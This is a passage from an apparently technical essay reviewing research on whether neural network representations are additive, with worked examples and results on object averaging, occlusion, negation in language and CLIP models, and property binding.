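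Suppose a neuron's input is divided by its neighbours' activity plus a constant c, and each object adds the same amount P to that activity. If two objects provide inputs a and b, the neuron's responses to them separately are a/(c + P) and b/(c + P), and its response to both together is (a + b)/(c + 2P). The slope relating the joint response to the sum of the separate responses is therefore (c + P)/(c + 2P). This is 0.5 when c is zero, which means the neuron averages the separate responses, and it approaches 1, or simple addition, as c grows.

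### Artificial networks fall in between

Tripp repeated the two-object experiment on AlexNet and VGG-16, two early convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across the image. He showed them 16 pairs of pictures, one above the other, and recorded the responses in the last three layers. In each layer, the typical response to a pair was between the average and the sum of the responses to the two pictures shown separately.

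*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) reports slopes of 0.60 for two objects and 0.42 for three in a late layer of VGG-16. Perfect averaging would give 0.50 and 0.33. Divisive normalisation fits both slopes well, because the constant that gives 0.60 for pairs predicts 0.43 for triplets. VGG-16 has no such division built into its hidden layers, so if this explanation is right, training must have produced something similar.

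An average slope can also obscure large differences between units. Mocz and colleagues found that the average slope was statistically indistinguishable from the human one in eight of the 15 layers they examined from five convolutional networks. But only 5–35% of the units in a layer had a slope between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with about 75% of the small patches of brain tissue that a scanner measures. In every layer except the last one of ResNet-50, the full pattern of activity for a pair was also less similar to the average of the single patterns than it was in people.

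*Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (Rajesh, Jacob and Arun, 2024) makes the broadest comparison. It covers 32 networks, including vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them. All 32 networks passed the test for averaging. But a network needed only a positive score to pass, and the paper describes the score as the slope itself, so a plain sum would apparently have passed too. The result does show that the response to several objects tends to rise with the responses to each one, across very different architectures.

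### What averaging would do to a probe

Suppose we train a linear probe for "red" on pictures of single objects. It gives a red object a score of 1 and any other object a score of 0, so we set the threshold at 0.5. If the network adds objects, a red ball still scores 1 when we put other objects beside it. If the network averages, the score depends on how many objects there are:

| Objects in the picture, one of them red | Sum | Average | Scaled by VGG-16's slopes |
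|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

With perfect averaging, a second object lowers the probe's score for the red ball to the threshold, and a third makes the probe miss it. With VGG-16's slopes, the probe would still detect the ball among two objects but not among three. The representation still encodes the red ball, and among pictures with three objects, those with a red one would still score higher than the rest, so only the threshold is wrong. Training the probe on pictures with varying numbers of objects would help, but one threshold has to work for all of them, and the margin shrinks as the number of objects grows.

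This calculation relies on the slopes, which may be misleading because they don't account for the baseline, the activation for an empty picture. In an exactly additive network, one unit might have a baseline of 10 and another a baseline of 20, with every object adding 1 to both. The first unit responds with 11 to each object alone, which sums to 22, and with 12 to the pair. The second responds with 21 to each object alone, which sums to 42, and with 22 to the pair. From the first unit to the second, the sum rises by 20 and the pair response by 10, so a line through both has a slope of 0.5, as averaging would produce, even though the network averages nothing.

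Jacob and colleagues found an extreme case of this in an untrained VGG-16, which had a slope of exactly 0.5 because it responded to every picture in nearly the same way. They rightly dismissed that result as trivial, but a milder version could affect trained networks. If baselines and object contributions vary independently across units, an additive network with a slope of 0.60 for pairs should have a slope of 0.43 for triplets, which is also what divisive normalisation predicts. The two explanations have opposite implications for the probe, which would keep working in the additive network. Telling them apart requires measuring the response to an empty picture and subtracting it.

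For the same reason, a failure to average isn't evidence that objects interact. Mocz and colleagues conclude from their results that convolutional networks distort an object's representation when another object is present, but exact addition also fails a test for averaging, without any distortion.

### Hidden objects inside a network

The experiments so far used objects that didn't overlap. Tripp also drew outlines of shapes and covered 20%, 50% or 90% of the image with black squares. Units in AlexNet and VGG-16 tended to keep their preferences among the shapes, as monkey neurons do, but the units' responses fell much more steeply. With half the image covered, units in VGG-16's second-last layer barely responded to any shape. The loss was smaller when the shapes were red and the squares black. The squares covered the same fraction of the image in both cases, so the loss depends on how easily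 the network can distinguish the shape from whatever covers it, as well as on how much is hidden.

People find it hard to pick out a disk that partly covers a square among displays of the same disk and square side by side. They are much quicker when the displays differ by a similar amount in their outlines but not through occlusion. This suggests that people represent a partly hidden square much like a whole one. Additivity requires this too, because the vector for "square" has to stay the same when something covers a corner. Jacob and colleagues found that, unlike in people, every layer of VGG-16 represented the occluded and unoccluded displays as further apart than the control displays, although the gap narrowed in later layers. Four other convolutional networks also lacked the human effect. Rajesh and colleagues later found that neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers came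 close to the human level.

The best opposing evidence comes from CLIP. Uselis and colleagues, who reconstructed the embeddings of two-object captions by adding object vectors, applied the same method to computer-generated pictures of three coloured cubes, spheres or cylinders. One set included occlusion.

| Measure | Without occlusion | With occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| R² using one vector per object, such as "red cube" | 0.72 | 0.70 |
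| R² using separate colour and shape vectors | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy of linear probes on the reconstructions | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Retrieval of the right scene | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Occlusion hardly changes the first three measures. Retrieval is more sensitive, and its error rate rises from 24% to 35%. Uselis and colleagues connect this rise to earlier findings that models like CLIP do worse as the number of objects grows, but both sets of pictures have three objects, so occlusion is the more likely cause.

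The small change in R² is weaker evidence than it looks. The strip of pixels had an R² of 0.96 even though the interaction erased half of object A in one image, and light occlusion in a large picture would affect an even smaller share of the pixels. So a network that only passed the visible pixels along could score well without representing anything behind the front object. Uselis and colleagues don't report how much of each object was hidden, or how an untrained network does on these pictures. On photorealistic scenes of two animals, an untrained image encoder had an R² of about 0.5, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for CLIP.

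The fixed number of objects matters too. If CLIP averages, each object in a three-object scene contributes a third of its single-object vector. When every scene has three objects, these contributions are fixed vectors, and the average is exactly their sum. Averaging can be distinguished from adding only when the number of objects changes, and there is some evidence of averaging when it does. On a two-dimensional map of CLIP's embeddings, two-object scenes lie roughly on the line between the embeddings of the two objects shown alone, as averages would. Uselis and colleagues also edited two-object embeddings by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. Probes read the edited CLIP embeddings correctly 98% of the time when the vectors were estimated from two-object scenes, but 86% of the time when they came from single-object pictures. For Meta's DINOv2, the same change reduced accuracy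 from 97% to 77%. Averaging would have this effect because it makes the single-object vectors twice as long as they should be for a two-object scene, though other differences between the two kinds of picture could also contribute.

Non-additivity in the image carries over only partly to the representation. In CLIP, occlusion makes the right scene harder to find but leaves most of the additive structure intact, though the amount of occlusion is unknown and may be modest. Older convolutional networks handle hidden shapes much worse. Where averaging does occur, it makes a representation non-additive even when the objects don't touch and the image is a perfect sum. Whether the pixels add up is therefore a poor guide to whether the activations do. Adding a third object in plain view could cause more errors in a probe trained on single objects than hiding a corner of one object behind another.

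## What does "not" do to a representation?

The additive formula can't handle negation by adding the same "not" vector to both "hot" and "cold", because the change that "not" has to make depends on the word it applies to. Some language models contain something close to a fixed "not" vector, but it mainly marks that a negation is present. Later layers still have to compute its effect on the meaning, and they often fail.

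### Why a fixed vector can't negate

Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, point out that "not blue" is still about colour. They therefore divide a word's vector into a part for its domain (colour) and a part for its value (blue), and require negation to keep the domain and reverse the value. They also want negation to shrink the value, because "not bad" is weaker praise than "good".

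Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first for the domain (temperature) and the second for the value (from cold to hot). If negation reverses the value and halves it, we get:

| | Affirmed | Negated | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | (0, −3) |
| cold | (1, −2) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |

"Not" has to lower the second number by 3 for "hot" and raise it by 3 for "cold". The best fixed vector for "not" is the average of these two shifts, (0, 0), which changes nothing. The interaction term, (0, 6), is longer than the difference between "hot" and "cold", (0, 4).

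Double negation causes another problem. Adding a fixed vector twice moves the activation twice as far in the same direction, so "not not hot" would be even further from "hot" than "not hot" is. Multiplying the second number by −½ avoids both problems. It turns (1, 2) into (1, −1) and then (1, 0.5), which is mildly hot. Hermann and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a model in which each word has a vector and a matrix that multiplies its neighbour's vector. Their requirements force the vector for "not" to be zero, so its matrix alone produces the negation.

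A network could still represent negation additively if it used a third number as a flag. "Hot" would be (1, 2, 0), "not hot" (1, 2, 1), "cold" (1, −2, 0) and "not cold" (1, −2, 1). Each phrase is then exactly the sum of a word vector and a flag vector, and linear probes can read both the word and the flag. But no linear probe can read whether the thing described is on the warm side, which is true of "hot" and "not cold" and false of "cold" and "not hot". In any additive representation, "hot" plus "not cold" equals "cold" plus "not hot", so a probe's scores for the first two phrases have the same total as its scores for the other two. The first two scores therefore can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it. This is the exclusive-or problem again, and solving it takes a later, non-additive step that combines the flag with the word.

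### Suppression or construction?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for each token at every layer. Within a layer, *attention* copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a component called an MLP then processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activation.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why negation is harder for a language model than ordinary recall. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each make "Italy" more likely, and the two effects add up. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "not" isn't associated with particular answers that it could make more likely. If "not" always changed the scores in the same way, it would shift the preference between "dog" and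 "frog" by the same amount after "not an amphibian" as after "not a mammal", even though "dog" is right in the first case and "frog" in the second.

They consider two ways in which a model might get the right answer:

- **Suppression:** the model promotes the names of animals in general, then lowers the scores of the amphibians.
- **Construction:** the model builds a new vector for "not an amphibian", which promotes animals such as dogs directly.

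Some earlier studies of language models favoured the view that "not" suppresses a representation, because they had found attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) that lower the scores of the words they attend to.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair is negated and the other isn't. A model is right if it gives the correct answer a higher score than the answer to the other prompt, so guessing would be right half the time. They also measured *sensitivity*, the share of pairs in which negating the prompt moves the model's preference in the right direction, even if not far enough to change the answer. They tested six open models, none of which had been tuned to follow instructions:

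| Model | Accuracy, not negated | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

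The models do badly on negated prompts. For example, one completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Adding "not" still moves the preference in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but in about half the cases the shift is too small to change the answer.

### From "not gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process negation. Attention first copies "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at "amphibian" whether the prompt was negated. In a two-dimensional projection at layer 11, negation moved most activations in roughly the same direction. The researchers think it plausible that the activation here is the vector for "amphibian" plus a vector for "not", which would be the flag from the example above.

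Next, attention in the middle layers carries the result to the last token. To find which layers do this, the researchers blocked attention from the last token to every earlier token except the first, which has no content, in a few layers at a time. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they did this around layer 14. They found the same layers by replacing the attention output with that from the non-negated prompt.

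They then used a technique called the logit lens to convert the attention output directly into scores for words. The output promoted "solid" when the prompt said "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They had another language model judge the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers. For over 80% of prompts, it labelled at least one word as related to "not Y", where Y is the negated concept. For over 30% of prompts, it labelled one of the words whose scores fell most as related to Y. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14. The models therefore seem to both construct a representation of "not Y" and suppress Y, with construction the more important.

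Finding one related word among ninety is an easy test, so the 80% may be too generous. The comparison with 30% is more informative, because suppression was judged by a similar test. In the examples, "not" leads to "solid" when combined with "gas" and to "inland" when combined with "near the ocean". The vector that reaches the last token therefore depends on the combination, which a fixed vector can't do.

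Finally, MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn this vector into an answer. The researchers used an SAE to look for the responsible directions. For operating systems that are not open source, one direction promoted "Windows" and ".exe". But they found directions like this for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected by hand. For the rest, the directions had no clear meaning, or the effect came from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

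The errors come mostly from attention in later layers, around layer 17 in Llama, which promotes words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not". Blocking attention from a suitable layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the best layer for each model. During OLMo-2's training, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply and then partly recovered, which suggests that the model learned early to promote associated words.

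### A nearly constant signal

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found similar failures in newer models. They negated questions from six existing benchmarks, producing prompts such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid would be correct, but when the eight models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated one 37–71% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

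The models tend to give certain answers to negated questions, and they repeat their answer to the original question more often when it is one of those answers. They might be treating "not" as a typing error, since the negated questions are odd, but that wouldn't explain this pattern.

In Google's Gemma 3-12B, negating a question changed the activation at the prompt's last token in much the same way across questions. This comparison included only questions on which the model successfully switched to another answer. At layer 22, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change. Subtracting the mean change from the activation of a negated prompt restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

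This is the best evidence for a "not" vector in a language model. It is still only an approximation: a cosine of 0.853 leaves about 27% of a change's squared length outside the shared direction, and more than half the answers didn't change back. The shared vector also doesn't contain the new answer. Later layers produce that in three ways:

- Some attention heads pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
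- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Some MLP neurons promote particular cities, such as Paris.

These neurons tend to promote the same few candidates in a category, whatever the original answer was. A fixed vector could therefore reproduce part of how the model handles negation. For example, a constant push towards "Paris" works for "The capital of Spain is not" but gives the wrong answer when the country is France.

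In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions made this weakness worse. It raised the share of changed answers in Gemma from 58% to 97%, but the model gave the same answer to most questions in a category. Answer diversity, which is one minus the share of the most common answer, fell from 91% to 8%. When the original answer was already the favourite, the model became less likely to change it (19% of the time, down from 34%). Yoon and colleagues got better results by measuring how negation already changed the model's scores on each question, then training the model to make that change larger. With this method, the model also changed its answer 97% of the time, but answer diversity was 87%.

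Yoon and colleagues attribute failures to a correction that is too weak, whereas Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a separate shortcut in late layers. Yoon and colleagues found that one attention head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when negation succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when the model repeated its answer. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons made the model give a new answer in 41% of the failed cases. The two explanations are compatible, because a weak correction and a strong shortcut both leave the original answer ahead.

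### Forbidden concepts stay active

If "not" works as a flag, the negated concept should remain in the activations. The nearest direct test uses instructions rather than statements. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B to describe, for example, an arctic environment. Some prompts added "Include white bear in the description", some added "Do not mention white bear", and some added nothing. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes for 17 concepts on ordinary sentences, then applied them to the activations from these prompts. They excluded any case in which the model named the forbidden concept.

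At the layer where the effect was largest, the average probe score over all tokens was 0.16 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, 0.76 when it asked for the concept, and 0.79 when it forbade it. Across all the experiments, though, the score was somewhat higher when the prompt asked for the concept than when it forbade it, and much lower when the prompt didn't mention it. So forbidding a concept doesn't generally make it more active than asking for it does, though the story about trying not to think of a white bear might suggest otherwise.

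Since the prompt contains the words "white bear", a probe could just be detecting those words. The researchers therefore also tried "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and the score was still 0.66. At the last token, the effect of a direct ban was strongest in the first few layers and then faded, while the effect of a request lasted, so later layers may remove some of the concept. Text written under the ban was also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text written without any instruction.

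The evidence is correlational, and a model could hardly avoid mentioning white bears without representing them at all. Not mentioning something is also different from denying it. But an additive flag would produce this result, which is a problem for using concept probes as monitors. A high score for "violence" could mean that the model is about to describe violence or that someone has told it not to. Truth probes have a related difficulty with negated statements, which a later section covers.

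### Image-text models that ignore "not"

CLIP-like models do much worse. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, which has 79,000 test items covering photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, the model chooses the correct caption for an image from four options. On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption stated what was in the picture, and 3% of the time when it stated what was not in it.

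Guessing would score 25%, so the 3% score needs an explanation. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and the options include "This image does not include a cat", which is true, and "This image does not include a dog", which is false. A model that ignores "not" will choose the false caption, because only "dog" matches the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP usually makes this mistake. Larger versions of CLIP, with up to seven times as many parameters, did no better on the captioning task, and neither did two newer kinds of model.

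Fine-tuning can produce the opposite error, where "not" effectively overwhelms the rest of the caption. Alhamoud and colleagues studied ConCLIP, a version of CLIP that another group had trained on captions with negation. They found that it mapped captions of the form "A but not B" to nearly the same point, whatever A and B were. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that ConCLIP scored 99.7% on its own validation set but 25.7% on multiple-choice negation questions about another set of photographs.

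### Can one vector per caption respect logic?

*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) proves that no model that scores captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, can be perfectly logical. The proof requires a true caption to have a cosine of exactly 1 with the image and a false caption to have a cosine of exactly −1.

The caption "a cat or a dog" is true of both a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, so both pictures must point in the same direction as the caption, and therefore as each other. The caption "a cat" is true of the cat picture, so it must point in that direction too. But it is false of the dog picture, so it must also point in the opposite direction, which is impossible.

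The requirement of exact values does nearly all the work here. It forces any two true captions of a picture to have identical directions, even "a cat" and "a sofa". Brody calls the result a limiting case and leaves looser versions open. In practice, CLIP only has to give the true caption a higher score than the false one, and a small example shows that this is much easier. Suppose the embeddings of four pictures are:

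| Picture | Embedding |
|---|---|
| neither cat nor dog | (1, −1, −1) |
| cat only | (1, 1, −1) |
| dog only | (1, −1, 1) |
| cat and dog | (1, 1, 1) |

These are additive. If the caption "a cat" is (0, 1, 0) and "not a cat" is (0, −1, 0), the true caption always has the higher score. The vector (1, 1, 1) works for "a cat or a dog", (−1, 1, 1) for "a cat and a dog", and (−1, 1, −1) for "a cat but not a dog". Their negations use the opposite vectors. So one vector per caption can handle "not", "or" and "and" here, but it can't handle "a cat or a dog but not both", for the same reason that no probe could tell which phrases were on the warm side.

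If the image embeddings had interaction terms, this caption would be possible too, but the embeddings would need many more dimensions. With n concepts that can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ kinds of picture, and a model that handles every logical combination needs at least 2ⁿ dimensions. The smaller CLIP models have 512 dimensions, which is enough for nine concepts. Additive embeddings occupy only n + 1 dimensions, so they can't handle most complicated combinations, though they can handle simple negation.

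The example also shows that a single vector can represent "not a cat". Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) argue in *SpaceVLM* that this is impossible, because the pictures that fit the description include dogs, apples and everything else. They try to prove that no vector can score every picture without a cat above every picture with one, but their calculation shows only that a vector can't have a large positive similarity to many unrelated pictures at once. The "not a cat" vector in the example works because its similarity to cats is strongly negative, and in general it would be enough for other pictures to score around zero. CLIP's failure must therefore come from what it learned. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point to the training data. People who write captions on the web seldom mention what is missing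 from a picture, so a model can do well in training while mostly ignoring "not". They add that it may be hard for one vector to handle negation and several other demands at once, such as recording which colour belongs to which object.

### A "not" direction in CLIP

CLIP's text encoder represents negation internally. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions. By layer 4 of the encoder, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time in all three sizes of CLIP they tested. The information was clearest in the middle layers.

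They then used the classifier's weights as a steering vector. At each layer, they shifted the caption's activation slightly towards the "not" direction while roughly preserving its length. They tested this on 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", with 25,000 photographs to search. A separate vision-language model judged whether the top result fitted the query and lacked the unwanted object. Steering raised the success rate from 44.9% to 54.3%, about the same as the 53.1% for a version of CLIP fine-tuned on a dataset of 12 million items. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher when two smaller models were used as judges. On ten unusual queries, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors", steering raised the number of correct top results from six to eight, but ten queries are too few to show much. Steering too strongly made the results worse.

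Adding a fixed vector n to a finished caption embedding would change each picture's inner product with the caption by the picture's inner product with n, whatever the caption said. "A kitchen with no fridge" and "a street with no cars" would get the same adjustment, which couldn't remove fridges from one set of results and cars from the other. But Sammani and colleagues also steered inside the encoder, where later layers can combine the stronger "not" signal with "fridge", and this could explain why a fixed vector helped. Limiting the steering to the layers where the classifier was most accurate worked about as well, which fits this explanation. Some of the gain could also have come from favouring uncluttered pictures. If the steering did that, it would help on every query, because a picture with fewer objects is less likely to contain the unwanted one.

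The method depends on a fixed vector, but it probably works because the rest of the encoder isn't additive. Nearly half the top results were still wrong, so strengthening the flag evidently doesn't ensure that the encoder uses it correctly.

### Negation as subtraction

SpaceVLM, a method from Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues, handles negation without needing CLIP to represent "not". A small language model first splits a caption such as "a dog but not on grass" into an affirmative part, A ("a dog"), and an unwanted part, N ("on grass"), and CLIP embeds each part as usual. SpaceVLM then defines a region of embeddings that are within a certain angle of A's embedding but not within that angle of N's.

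Comparing an image with a whole region is awkward, so SpaceVLM uses the direction at the region's centre:

d = [sin(α + θ/2) · A − sin(α − θ/2) · N] / sin θ

Here α is the chosen angle and θ is the angle between A and N. Suppose α is 26°, within the recommended range. If A and N are 40° apart, d is about 1.12A − 0.16N. If they are 30° apart, d is about 1.31A − 0.38N. The method subtracts more of N when the two captions are harder to tell apart.

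The results on NegBench's multiple-choice questions are striking, given that CLIP itself doesn't change:

| Type of correct caption | VOC2007 photographs | COCO photographs | MSR-VTT videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what is there | 80.9% → 85.8% | 70.0% → 77.4% | 60.9% → 81.2% |
| Says what is not there | 3.0% → 84.2% | 6.6% → 71.8% | 15.6% → 34.0% |
| Says both | 58.0% → 76.8% | 38.4% → 50.0% | 18.3% → 60.3% |

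The method also raised a medical model's score at deciding whether a chest X-ray showed a particular abnormality from 45.5% to 67.4% (guessing would score 50%). But it doesn't work equally well everywhere, as the weak result for negated video captions shows. *HANCLIP* (2026) later gave negated captions their own regions too, but by training models to put affirmative, negated and mixed captions in separate parts of a curved space.

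SpaceVLM compares the image with a single vector, a weighted difference between two caption embeddings, although Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues describe the method as replacing a point with a region. If subtracting "on grass" lowers the scores of pictures with grass without affecting the match for dogs, the concept vectors must roughly follow the additive formula. But SpaceVLM represents "not" as a minus sign instead of giving it a vector. The minus sign reverses whatever comes after it, much like the matrix that Hermann and colleagues proposed.

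By splitting the caption beforehand, the language model also settles which word "not" applies to, which no sum of word vectors could do. "A beach with people but no dogs" and "a beach with dogs but no people" contain the same concepts and the same negation, so if each caption's embedding were the sum of "beach", "people", "dogs" and "not", the two would be identical. A network that had to record the difference in a single vector would need some way to attach "not" to "dogs" rather than "people", just as it needs some way to attach "red" to the car and "blue" to the house.

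## Can a sum record which property belongs to which object?

Write r, b, s and c for the vectors for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". If a network adds them up, a red square beside a blue circle gets the same vector as a blue square beside a red circle:

(r + s) + (b + c) = (b + s) + (r + c)

Adding a baseline does not distinguish the two sums, because it is the same in both. Such a representation is a *bag of concepts*. It records which concepts are present but not how they are combined, so it lacks *binding*, a record of which properties belong to the same object.

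A sum can still record the binding if its parts are whole objects. Suppose each object has its own vector, so that "red square" needn't equal r + s. Swapping the colours then changes the total by

f(red square) + f(blue circle) − f(blue square) − f(red circle)

This is the interaction term again, with "blue circle" in place of "neither red nor square". In the additive network from the first section, both pictures add up to (8, 5). In the network with an interaction, the red square has the vector (6, 7) instead of (6, 4), so the picture containing it adds up to (8, 8), while the swapped picture still adds up to (8, 5). The difference, (0, 3), is the interaction. A network that adds up objects can therefore record binding only if the concepts within each object interact.

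### CLIP's two encoders disagree about binding

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on pictures of two objects. Each picture came with two captions, one correct and one with the objects' properties swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time for simple coloured shapes and 50% of the time for photorealistic animals. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time in both cases.

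They then trained separate linear probes on the image embeddings and the caption embeddings. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube, from eight options. On new scenes, the image probes were right 96% of the time for shapes and 95% for animals, and the caption probes 100% for both. So each encoder records the binding, even though comparing an image with a caption doesn't reveal it.

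The baseline for these scores is one in two rather than one in eight, because a perfect bag of concepts would narrow the cube's colour to the two colours in the scene. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to recognise every property without linking it to an object, and probes still scored 66% on images and 85% on captions. CLIP clearly beats the control, but the 85% suggests that some binding information survives even when training does not reward it.

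The image and caption encoders seem to store the binding along different directions. The weights of the image probes and the caption probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix to multiply the caption embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on new scenes rose from 58% to 95% for shapes and from 50% to 94% for animals. On real photographs with swapped captions from the SugarCrepe benchmark, it rose from 62% to 74%.

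Most of this evidence comes from scenes with two objects. As the number of objects grew, the image probes' scores fell from about 90% to about 60%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested DINOv2 on harder images, each with 18 coloured shapes. They measured how much a probe could learn about which colours went with which shapes, beyond what a list of the colours and shapes already reveals. A linear probe on the model's summary vector recovered 0.8% of this information. Probes that can multiply entries of the vector did much better, as a later section explains. A probe that could also attend to separate patches of the image recovered 94.1%. The network therefore keeps nearly all the binding information, but a linear probe can read little of it from the summary vector.

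### Scenes are roughly sums of objects

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues ask which vectors add up to the embedding of a two-object scene. They estimate a vector for each object and each concept by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it. In a second version, they average separately for each position, so "red cube" has one vector when it comes first in the scene's description and another when it comes second. The table shows the R² of the resulting sums for captions and for pictures of two animals.

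| Parts of the sum | CLIP, captions | Untrained, captions | CLIP, images | Untrained, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Objects, by position | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Concepts | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Concepts, by position | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Sums of objects fit well, and for captions a plain bag of concepts fits nearly as well. But a bag of concepts that explains 83% of the variance contains no information about which property belongs to which object. That information must be in the other 17%, so dismissing the 17% as noise would lose all of it.

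R² is so high because most of the variation between caption embeddings comes from which things the captions mention, and swapping two words barely changes an embedding. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, measured the distance between captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" and their swapped versions. In one standard version of CLIP, the average distance was 0.24, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

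The image scores need more care, because the concept sum improves from 0.30 to 0.71 when it uses positions. If the concept vectors themselves depend on position, as this jump suggests, their sum is no longer a bag of concepts. "Red, first" plus "square, first" plus "blue, second" plus "circle, second" differs from the sum for the swapped scene, so the position shows which colour goes with which shape. (This is a simple role-filler code, the subject of the next section.)

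Even so, no linear probe can use such a sum to detect a red square regardless of its position. A red square and a blue circle can appear in two orders. Together, those two scenes contain the same eight position-specific concepts as the two scenes made from a red circle and a blue square, so no linear probe can separate the two pairs of scenes, just as none could separate the warm phrases from the cold ones in the section on negation. Position-specific sums therefore can't explain why CLIP's objects are so easy to read with linear probes.

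### Removing the concepts

Uselis and colleagues also subtracted the concept vectors from each embedding and trained new linear probes on what was left. They counted a scene as correct only if every concept or object in it scored higher than every one that was absent.

| Subtracted from CLIP's embeddings | Concepts, captions | Objects, captions | Concepts, images | Objects, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
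| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Concept vectors | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Object vectors | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Probes could still identify the objects in 99% of captions and 85% of images after the concepts were subtracted from CLIP's representations. If CLIP were a bag of concepts, nothing useful would have remained. The result is direct evidence of interactions within objects, and shows that the small share of variance outside the bag of concepts is enough to tell objects apart.

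The arithmetic nearly guarantees the result in the last row, so it is much weaker evidence that the object vectors are responsible for object recognition than Uselis and colleagues take it to be. An object's vector is the average embedding of the scenes that contain it. After we subtract these averages, the remainders have roughly the same average whichever object is present, and a linear probe trained on them can do no better than a constant guess. The score also falls to 0.01 or less in untrained networks.

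Results from untrained networks also make the middle row harder to interpret. In an untrained image encoder, object recognition fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 when the concepts were removed, so some of the interaction in images comes from the architecture. Training made a clearer difference for captions. Object recognition fell from 0.60 to 0.26 in the untrained encoder but barely fell in CLIP.

### Swapping one object for another

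The section on occlusion described edits that replace one object's vector with another's. Their high scores came only from scenes whose two objects had no concept in common. Uselis and colleagues also tested scenes in which the objects shared a colour or a shape. Here is how often the edited embedding was closest to that of the intended scene:

| CLIP embeddings of | Nothing shared | A shared concept |
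|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Rendered 3D shapes | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Flat shapes | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Uselis and colleagues suggest that the two objects interface because their vectors overlap. CLIP may instead record that red is present but not how many things are red. The embedding of a red cube beside a red sphere would then contain "red" about once, while the sum of the two object vectors contains it twice. Subtracting the red cube's vector would therefore also remove the sphere's red. Weaker edits often worked better in these scenes, which fits both explanations.

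Combining separately computed object vectors can fail too. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that CLIP's text vectors for single objects, such as "large red rubber sphere", were nearly perfect at finding images with the right properties. But averaging several of these vectors into one query gave a recall of only 0.094 among the top ten results, compared with 0.230 for ordinary CLIP.

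### CLIP seems to memorise its objects

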